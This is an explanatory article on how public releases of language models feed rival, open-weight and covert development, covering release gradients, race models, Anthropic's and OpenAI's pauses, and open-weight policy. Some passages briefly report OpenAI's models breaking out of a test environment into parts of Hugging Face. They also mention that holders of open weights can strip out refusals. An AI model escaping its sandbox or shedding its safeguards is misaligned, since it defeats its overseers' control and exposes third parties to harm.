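# How public releases of language models affect rival, open and secret development elsewhere

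## How a language model spreads beyond the company that built it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Modern ones also write software, work through mathematics and operate a computer on a user's behalf. In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released a language model as ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try on a website. Rivals in the United States, Europe and China have since built their own models, and many let anyone download them.

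People disagree about how far public releases caused this spread and whether it is welcome. Some think each release feeds a race among companies and governments. Others favor wide release because it keeps a powerful technology from belonging to a handful of owners. Still others expect the spread to happen whatever anyone does and would focus on preparing for it. Part of the disagreement is about matters of fact: what a company hands over when it releases a model, who can use it, and what the company can take back.

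In late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the *leading labs*. Any other developer trying to match them, whether a company, a volunteer group or a state, is a *follower*. The *frontier* is the highest capability that any public model has reached by a given date.

### Training, weights and the cost of each

To build a language model, a developer first gathers and cleans an immense collection of text, much of it from the internet. It then trains a neural network, made of layers of simple connected calculating units, to predict that text. Each connection has a strength, stored as a number. When the network predicts wrongly, the training software adjusts these numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 survey by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses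 tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

In a second stage, the developer turns the raw predictor into something people can use by training it further on chosen examples and rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer can check. The model also learns to refuse dangerous requests at this stage. The main *safeguards* against misuse are these trained refusals, monitoring use and banning accounts.

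Training a language model produces a very long list of numbers, the *weights*. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model or modify it. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), and would fit on an ordinary external hard drive.

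Producing that file is the expensive part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The training software works through the whole collection of text and recalculates the weights again and again, and the developer also pays for experiments and failed attempts. The number of arithmetic operations used to train a model is its *training compute*. Once the weights exist, producing an answer takes only the calculations for that answer.

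Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies by the researcher Ben Cottier covering the period up to November 2022, estimates that the computing for the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $12 million. Including trial and error, the estimate rises to about $49 million, with a range of $15 million to $130 million. Someone who downloaded BLOOM, a free model of similar size, could run it for a day for about $240 and generate 150 million words. The same amount of text from OpenAI's paid service cost about $4,000. Running a model for a very large audience would cost far more. Cottier roughly estimated that the largest practicable use of a GPT-3-like model would cost a fifth as much as developing it.

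Prices for current models are also low. When Amazon (2026) announced its Ergo model on 1 December, it reported an average cost of $1.41 per task on its in-house software engineering test.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the release of a model from real access to it, since a download is of little use without machines to run it on. Hardware requirements vary widely. OpenAI published two gpt-oss models in August 2025, and the larger could run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and the smaller on a device with 16, according to ETCentric's *Open-Weight Models Are a First from OpenAI in AWS Catalog* (2025). Kimi K3 would need about twenty of the 80-gigabyte chips just to load. A company or university laboratory can manage that, but most individuals would have to rent the hardware or use a copy that someone else runs.

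### Degrees of release

Companies can give outsiders some access to a model without giving them the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options on a scale from fully closed to fully open. More open releases make outside research and auditing easier, but they also make misuse harder to control.

| Degree of release | What an outsider gets | What the developer can still withdraw |
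|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A paper or a selection of outputs | Everything except the news that the model works |
| Chatbot | Conversation through the developer's own site or app | Any user's account, or the whole service |
| Programming interface (API) | Automated requests from the outsider's own software, and sometimes custom training on the developer's servers | Any customer's access, or the whole service |
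| Downloadable weights | A complete copy to run, alter and pass on | The developer's own hosted service, but no copy |
| Full open source | The weights, plus the training data and code needed to study or repeat the training | The developer's own hosted service, but no copy |

A demonstration gives outsiders little to examine. Google showed its image generator Imagen this way, and Solaiman notes that a developer can pick examples that make the system look good. A model is even more closed when only a few insiders know it exists. *Covert development* means building a powerful model while hiding the project from other governments and the public.

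Outsiders can use a *closed model* only through its developer's chatbot or API, so the developer sees what they do with it. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts its model can monitor use, limit the number of requests, investigate abuse, cut off a user, update the safeguards and shut the model down. This control is incomplete. Solaiman reports that outsiders worked out the sizes of the GPT-3 models behind OpenAI's API by running standard tests on them. A developer that closes a customer's account also cannot recall the answers the customer has already saved.

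The biggest change on the scale comes when people can download the weights, which makes the model an *open-weight model*. The developer then loses every power on that list over the copies. Their holders can retrain the model for another purpose, strip out its refusals, compress it to run on cheaper machines, connect it to tools and pass on the result without the developer knowing. Websites that host models can delete them, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a real obstacle only for casual users, since determined ones can find or keep a copy elsewhere. The developer also cannot repair a fault in copies that other people hold. It can only publish a corrected version and hope that they switch. Defenders, such as the people who maintain widely used software, therefore have a limited *preparation window*, which is the time between a capability appearing in a closed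 model and becoming available without enforceable safeguards.

Licences give developers back a little control, at least over companies with something to lose by breaking them. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) describes terms ranging from almost no restrictions to conditions on revenue, branding and use. Kimi K3's licence, for instance, requires businesses that run the model as a service to make a separate agreement with Moonshot once their revenue passes $20 million. Lambert adds that the branding rules have largely not stuck and that courts have yet to test many of these terms.

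Journalists and companies often call all such models "open source", as the headline of Lv's article on Kimi K3 does. Strictly, an *open-source model* comes with its training data and code as well as its weights. With the weights alone, a follower can use the finished model but learns only part of how it was made. Few developers release everything. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, asks for.

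A model can also become more open after its launch. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, and used the intervals to study possible misuse with outside partners. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer a hosted version of its image generator Stable Diffusion before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Moonshot now seems to leave a short gap between launch and weights on purpose. Kimi K3 was available as a service on 16 July 2026, when *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reported its launch, and the weights followed on 27 July. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched on 23 October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release of the weights 13 days later.

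### Routes from one developer to another

*Diffusion* is the spread of models, methods, data and know-how from one developer to others. Cottier's *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models* defines it as an actor's acquiring something that already exists, and sets it apart from multiple discovery, in which two teams reach the same result independently. In practice the two are hard to separate, since both teams have usually read the same earlier work. The main routes are these:

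- Publicity: a rival learns that an approach works and is worth paying for.
- Published methods: papers, code and datasets show a rival how to do it.
- Hired staff: people bring experience that the papers leave out.
- Distillation: a developer trains its model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model.
- Published weights: a follower downloads the finished model and builds on it.
- Leaks and theft: someone obtains weights or secrets that their owner meant to keep.

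Publicity about a model can speed up development elsewhere even when nothing changes hands. Rethink Priorities ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that sped up the development of GPT-3-like models, ahead of donated computing power and free training software. Limited access to computing power held developers back most, followed by a shortage of people with the right expertise. The ranking is one researcher's judgement based on nine models, all from before ChatGPT, so it is better evidence about how such models began to spread than about how they spread in 2026.

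The same case studies show that these routes reinforce one another. Until May 2022, people usually obtained the weights of a GPT-3-like model by developing one themselves, with small changes to methods that others had published. Meta then gave approved researchers access to the weights of OPT-175B, its deliberate imitation of GPT-3. Cottier estimates that more people soon had that model than had ever built one like it. He also describes a "diffusion cascade", in which the spread of datasets, software tools and smaller models makes a large model easier for others to build, even if its owner never publishes it.

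Distillation, unlike imitation from papers, needs a working model to copy from, so it can help a follower catch up but cannot by itself take them past the frontier. Hiring is harder to trace. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, includes an April 2026 analysis that treats talent, alongside distillation, as a way for Chinese and open-model companies to compete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. But a careful thief would leave no public case, and the report cites research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers.

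### Who the followers are

Chinese companies now dominate the open-weight field. In Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models, every entry for 2023 came from Meta or the French company Mistral, but nine of the ten between January 2025 and August 2026 are Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is currently the strongest Chinese open-weight model. Other prominent Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models in Epoch AI's October 2026 comparison of hacking ability.

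Western companies also release open-weight models. Amazon published Ergo's weights in December 2026, explaining that customers wanted to run models on their own hardware and adapt them with their own data. Its announcement compares Ergo with Mistral Large 4, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which are all open-weight. The *lag* is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and a follower's model reaching it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December and Ergo 177 days behind. A leading lab can also release open-weight models, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

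Volunteer and academic groups work with far less money. EleutherAI, a decentralised collective, tried to replicate GPT-3 but fell short, while more than 1,000 researchers built BLOOM in a project called BigScience. Cottier was 85% confident that in the two years after GPT-3 no academic group, very small company, independent group or state laboratory had built a publicly known model of that class on its own. In November 2025, the non-profit institute Ai2 released Olmo 3 with its data and code. These groups contribute to diffusion mostly through the datasets, tools and documented methods they give away.

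State programmes vary more than any other kind of follower. According to Mozilla, a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Another government might build a model for its armed forces or intelligence services and publish nothing, so outsiders would have to infer the project's existence from its purchases, staff or electricity use.

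The dates below are those of first release, with a separate date for the weights where they came later.

| Model | Date |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February to November 2019, in stages |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 |
| LLaMA | February 2023 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026; weights 27 July |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026; weights early November |
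| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 |

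## The view that public releases feed a race

In 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic had an early version of its chatbot, Claude, but chose not to release it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast in February 2026 that the company had worried a release would "kick off an arms race", according to NDTV.

Many people who work in AI share that worry. They argue that a public release shows rivals that a product is feasible and customers want it, which brings money and staff into the field. It also gives rivals something to test and copy. Above all, it makes each developer afraid of being late, and a developer in a hurry can save weeks by testing less or by releasing a model before its safety researchers are satisfied. Its competitors then have a reason to do the same.

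In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, more than 1,000 people signed a letter calling for a six-month moratorium. The letter, which Contrary Research quotes, described an "out-of-control race to develop and deploy ever more powerful digital minds". Employees of the leading labs now use similar language. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that competition favours those ready to "move fastest and accept the most risk". Wolfe's colleague Leo Gao called the race "deadly". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) quotes both.

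Most of these people are describing competition to develop models, and only some blame public releases for it. The full view is that releases intensify competition and that competition erodes safety. Rethink Priorities found that publicity about GPT-3 sped up similar projects, which is some evidence for the first claim. The best-known argument for the second is a mathematical model from 2013.

### A race in which caution costs speed

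Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined a number of teams, n, competing to build the first true AI. The rules are these:

- Each team has a capability, c, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.
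- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams.

A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters. When µ is large, skill usually decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety, but when µ is small, a reckless team can easily overtake a more skilled one. Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

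Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.0, know this about each other, and have an enmity of 1. If the stronger team takes full precautions, its score is 0.4. The weaker team can then win by setting its safety just below 0.6. That gives it almost a 60% chance of success, whereas it gains nothing if the other team wins. To secure its lead, the stronger team has to cut its own safety to 0.4. This raises its score to 1.0, which the weaker team could only tie, and only by abandoning every precaution. The stronger team still wins, but with a 60% chance of disaster.

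In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the enmity in the example drops to 0.5, the leader's safety level rises to 0.8 and the risk falls to 20%.

A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of x / (en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. If teams do not know even their own capability, they all choose the same safety level, s = µ/(en). At that level, the gain and loss from cutting safety by a tiny amount, ε, are equal. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a rival. But in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster.

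The formulas give the following risks of disaster when µ is 2, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Three teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Three teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 50% | 19% | 25% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 53% | 23% | 32% |

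A third team usually raises the risk, and so does knowledge of the teams' capabilities. The effect of knowledge surprised Armstrong and colleagues, who called it "the curse of too much information". A team that knows it is weak has reason to take more risks, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind. But when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams lower the risk, because a weak team is then less likely to win. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five. And when µ and enmity are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

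On the race view, a public release moves most of these quantities in the wrong direction, because it attracts more teams, helps rivals catch up and shows everyone how capable the releasing team is. Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2013 that real researchers were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Public models and published test scores have ended much of that ignorance, although each lab can still hide what it has not released.

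The percentages are not forecasts, and several of the assumptions behind them don't hold for language models. The race model assumes a single finish line, but real developers release one model after another, and a company can come second and stay in business, as Moonshot has. That weakens the incentive to gamble, unless a future step, such as AI that automates AI research, makes a short lead decisive.

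Only some safety work slows a company down. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes training on human feedback as both safety research and a source of economic value, because it makes models more helpful as well as better behaved. Amodei has called for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to build safer systems, according to Fortune (2025). There are signs of such a race. Anthropic was the first developer to publish a policy tying stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But some safeguards do drive customers away. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic was trying to loosen safeguards on its Mythos and Fable models after customers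 complained about refusals.

In the model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, which is too optimistic. A careless developer that is behind in the race could also do serious damage with a year-old language model.

The model's largest gap is that it leaves out the effect of releases. It gives each team a fixed capability that does not depend on the other teams' work, so no team can copy another. Although the model can show that a close race between hostile teams is dangerous, it cannot show that releasing a chatbot makes the race closer.

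### What openness takes from the leader

Nick Bostrom, one of the model's three creators, addressed that missing step in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Bostrom used "openness" mainly to mean publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as practical. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them can work close to the frontier.

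A leader in such a crowded field can no longer pause or accept a safety measure that makes its system worse. Making an advanced system controllable might take six months of work that can begin only once the rest of the system is finished. A developer a year ahead could do that work, but a developer only a month ahead would lose its lead to someone less careful. Similarly, if a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a long lead could use it and stay ahead. More competitors also make it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

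Bostrom still thought developers should share safety techniques, and generally their goals and plans too, since rivals who expect to benefit from each other's success have less reason to hurry. In the 2013 model's terms, this kind of sharing lowers enmity. He thought openness about capabilities helps society prepare but may intensify the race.

A chatbot release belongs mostly in that mixed category, because the public learns what the model can do while the code and weights stay private. Bostrom's strongest argument therefore applies better to published methods and open-weight models than to ChatGPT.

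Bostrom also thought timing mattered, because methods published long before AI becomes dangerous would have spread by then anyway. A developer might therefore publish early and stop later. The leading labs have roughly followed this path. Bostrom noted in 2017 that researchers at Google and Facebook regularly presented their latest work at conferences, whereas Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable. But if a developer can stop sharing whenever it likes, publishing early does not commit it to sharing the benefits.

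### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude is the closest thing to a real test of restraint. According to *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic trained the model in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research before releasing it. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used the episode as a case study. Helen Toner, one of the paper's co-authors, was then on OpenAI's board.

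The paper is about costly signals, meaning statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it fails to follow through. Anyone can claim to care about safety, so outsiders learn more from a company that gives something up. The paper describes four ways to send such a signal:

- Tying hands: making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
- Sunk costs: paying at the outset, for example by building testing facilities.
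- Installment costs: accepting a price that falls due later.
- Reducible costs: paying at the outset for something that may earn the money back, such as research into models that are easier to interpret.

The paper treated Anthropic's delay as an installment cost because the company gave up future revenue. It contrasted the delay with the release of ChatGPT, which appeared to have set off "frantic corner-cutting" elsewhere. It also judged the long safety document that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023 to be a less successful signal than the delay.

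Amodei later said that by holding Claude back, Anthropic "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI", which supports the idea that restraint set the company back competitively. He estimates that the world got "a few months" in return. That is hard to verify, because he runs the company whose restraint he is describing and nobody can observe what would have happened if Claude had been released in 2022. He also recalled that a couple of other companies could see how powerful such models were, which Anthropic could not prevent by withholding its own.

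Anthropic's restraint lasted until OpenAI released ChatGPT. Amodei recalled that the company then reasoned that "the arms race has kicked off" and that it could now release its own model. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

In September 2023, Anthropic adopted a policy under which it would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Anthropic now argues in the policy that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, as PC Gamer reported. An Anthropic executive told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

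This is good evidence for the race view, since a company whose founders left OpenAI over safety loosened its main safety promise and named competition as a reason. But a company can also use its rivals as an excuse for something it wanted to do anyway. Either way, a public pledge binds a company only if breaking it has serious consequences, and the consequences here were evidently not serious enough to deter the company.

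Anthropic still showed some restraint. Six weeks later, on 7 April 2026, it published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided was too good at hacking for general release. It gave selected technology partners access so that defenders would have a head start, as the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes.

### Delay, discretion and coordination

People who hold the race view want developers to delay risky releases and publish less about how to make models more capable. Anthropic has done some of both. Its experience also shows why people who hold this view increasingly ask for coordination, since a developer that delays releases alone falls behind its rivals.

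*Coordinated Pausing*, an early scheme, proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when they find them. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for slowing AI development, in case the world needs them, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Amodei signed it. According to a count quoted by Mowshowitz, the signatories included about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws went further and called on the labs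 to work together on pacing. In their letter, published on the New York State Assembly website (2026), they described coordination as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Whether labs can agree to slow down depends partly on what kind of problem they face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. A promise to slow down is then worthless without a penalty for breaking it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma. Each side would prefer that both hold back, because the race could bring war or a loss of control, and each races only because it fears that the other will. If they are right, reliable inspection might be enough to persuade both sides to hold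 back.

Companies face additional obstacles to slowing down. One signatory, Geoff Penington, pointed out that rivals who agree to slow down may break antitrust law. If only American labs slowed down, followers would have time to catch up, particularly the Chinese developers of open-weight models.

OpenAI's decision to slow down in August 2026 counts against the claim that no lab can do so alone. The company paused some of its work and delayed its Astra model because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework. Anthropic had said days earlier that it did not need to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Andrew Freedman of the safety non-profit Fathom, who argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. Competition for staff can therefore favour caution, which the 2013 model does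 not allow for. Still, the pause was partial, and it came after an incident in July in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into parts of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

Critics of the race view worry that calling AI development a race can itself do harm. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of describing AI development as one. A government that believes it is in a race may cut corners on safety and regulation, or treat another country's research as a threat even if that country had no plan to compete. They suggested looking for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

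Their argument fits the 2013 model well, because enmity is an attitude that talk can change. A developer's response also depends on how close it thinks its rivals are, and it may be wrong about that.

Some evidence suggests that companies promote the story of a race because it helps them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on later work with Ó hÉigeartaigh, describes technology companies promoting the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen used the race as a reason to go faster when he called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay opposing AI safety regulation.

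People who warn against a race can also contribute to it. Amodei held Claude back because he feared an arms race, and later treated the arms race as a reason to release it. If Anthropic had described ChatGPT as one company's product launch, the case for releasing Claude in response would have been weaker.

But Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that the rhetoric also reflected real changes, including companies' competition for a small pool of researchers. That competition has grown since. Amodei said in February 2026 that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" (Fortune, 2026). More careful language might reduce hostility between governments, but it would do little about a company's need to win customers.

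### The case for gradual deployment

OpenAI has long argued the opposite. In a February 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, the company argued that releasing a series of gradually stronger models is safer than keeping them private and revealing a very powerful one all at once. Gradual release, it said, would give people and governments time to see what AI does, adapt to it and write rules. The developer would also learn from real use, including misuse that its testers did not foresee, and could correct mistakes while the stakes are still fairly low.

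A serious reply to the race view is that if research continues at the same speed whether or not the public sees the results, withholding models only makes the next public jump bigger. Bostrom's paper supports part of this reply, since he expected openness about capabilities to help people plan. The history of the race view also supports part of it, since the call for a moratorium came only after millions of people had used ChatGPT.

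OpenAI's argument is weaker if releases speed up the research. The steps are then smaller but come sooner, and society may have no more time to prepare than it would without the releases. OpenAI's argument and the race view therefore disagree mainly about how much of the industry's speed comes from public releases.

Gradual deployment also cannot reveal dangers that appear before a model is public. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, before any customer could have reported a problem. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that the company might have to slow development to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels". Altman still wanted society to adapt step by step, but he no longer assumed that steady releases would give it enough time.

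Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview was a compromise between the two positions. The public learned what the model could do, and selected defenders could use it, but attackers could not sign up for an account. Rivals could still learn from the 244-page report that such a model was possible.

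## The view that wide release is the better policy

OpenAI defends gradual release as the safer way to introduce a risky technology. Other supporters of wide release have different reasons. Some ask developers to publish weights so that no small group of companies controls AI. Others ask the US government to let American companies release models quickly, open or closed, so that the country stays ahead of China. These groups often oppose the same rules, but their aims can conflict, because when an American company publishes weights, its Chinese rivals can use them too.

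### Who gets to use and change a model

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known case for open weights in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*. He expected open models to overtake closed ones, as the free operating system Linux had overtaken its closed rivals, partly because anyone could modify it. He added that Meta could afford to give away its Llama models because its business did not depend on selling access to them. Lambert (2026) still recommends the essay in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* as one of the clearest accounts of Meta's reasons.

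Two years later, on 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations argued for open models in an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They were responding to growing speculation that the Trump administration might restrict such models, which Chow (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*. The first signatories included the chip maker Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and the data company Palantir. By 3 August, the copy on Microsoft's website, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 signatories, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon.

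The letter argues that start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. They can run it on their own machines, keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. Open models may also hold down the price of closed ones, much as generic medicines do with branded drugs, a comparison that daily.dev's *Open weights are quietly closing up* repeats. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers account for about 88% of American companies' working use of AI through APIs, which gives some reason to worry about concentration. Its author works for Reflection, an open-weight developer that signed the letter.

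Jie Tang, the founder of the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), made a similar case in an internal memo in July. Tang wrote that frontier AI should stay broadly accessible, and that security comes from wide participation and oversight rather than technological barriers. According to The Next Web's *Zhipu’s founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone*, Reuters had just reported that Beijing was considering curbs on the best Chinese open models, so Tang may have been arguing against his own government.

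Many of these advocates stand to gain. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs a model, and Google and OpenAI could sign the letter while keeping their best models closed. Anthropic, which also sells closed models, had not signed when Axios covered the letter in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). It did join Nvidia in opposing blanket bans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Artzi complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow.

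Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) give a more detached account in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They agree that open weights let more people decide what a model may do, whereas the developer of a closed model decides alone. A hospital or bank can adapt an open model to confidential records without sending them to anyone. Researchers can examine the model's inner workings and repeat an experiment on the same model years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed ones. Researchers can also study behaviour that safeguards would suppress, as one team did when it used models without safety filters to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech.

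But Kapoor and colleagues also found limits. Researchers need the training data to trace a model's bias to its source, and most developers don't release it. James Landay of Stanford University makes the same complaint in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026). Open weights are also unlikely to reduce the dominance of the few companies that supply chips and computing power. They spread control over how people use AI much more widely than control over who can build it.

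Lambert, who builds open models, expects them to lag behind closed models and complement them. He values open models for education, innovation and competition. If he is right that they will lag, open weights will prevent a monopoly on useful AI but leave the most powerful systems with the leading labs.

### Countries that build on foreign weights

Governments that want to be more self-reliant in AI also have reason to want open weights, which they can adapt into national models. *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counted 184 state-backed projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. The count covers projects outside the United States and China that aim to make a country more self-reliant in AI. Most of the national models whose origins are known are adapted from foreign open-weight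 models. Three-fifths of those foreign models are American, and Llama is the most common.

About 40% of the model projects train from scratch, because governments fear that foreign suppliers could cut them off. That fear became more reasonable in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). The US government could not have cut off a copy running on a ministry's own computers this way.

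The models that countries train from scratch are far weaker than frontier models, but some are good enough for a particular job. The canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, Switzerland's national model, to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that the adapted model translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout.

Open weights reduce a country's dependence on foreign companies but don't end it. Chatham House judges foreign open models much better for middle powers than foreign closed ones, but warns that some dependence remains. A country that downloads a model still relies on someone else to make the next one. It may also replace an American supplier with a Chinese one, as the Centre for Future Generations points out in a paper on Europe. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) describes China's approach as giving away the weights and selling the technology around them, much as Huawei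 did with telecoms equipment.

Chinese models have spread fast. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) cites a study of OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. The study found that Chinese open models' share of use on OpenRouter rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later. Chinese models were largely absent from the government projects before 2025 and now appear in projects in six countries.

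### How to measure the added risk

These benefits come with a risk of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues argue that we should measure the *marginal risk*, which is how much an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models, web searches and older software. Withholding a model doesn't protect anyone if the model only repeats what is in an encyclopedia.

Their test has six steps. They applied it to the use of AI to find flaws in software, which attackers can then exploit:

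1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here the attackers could be lone hackers, small groups or states.
2. Describe the risk without open models. Attackers already had automatic tools, such as "fuzzers", which feed a program strange inputs until something breaks. They also need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Companies search their own code with the same tools, pay outsiders who report flaws, and build several layers of protection so that one flaw is not enough.
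4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search with an open model. Closed models were also an imperfect alternative, because a developer watching its customers cannot easily tell an attacker from a security engineer.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with any added risk. Language models can improve fuzzers and help explain malicious software, and defenders have better access to their own systems.
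6. State the assumptions. The main one was that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools. The analysis also assumed that they would invest in using them, and that stronger models would not dramatically shift the balance towards attackers.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. But when they applied the same test to sexual images altered to show real people, they judged the marginal risk considerable and good defences hard to find. Users can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, run it on a phone or laptop and easily get around its safeguards.

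The low rating for software flaws dates from February 2024, and the assumptions behind it have weakened, so anyone applying the test today would have to start again from the first step. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to preserve the defenders' advantage, and an open-weight model of equal ability would end that advantage. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability.

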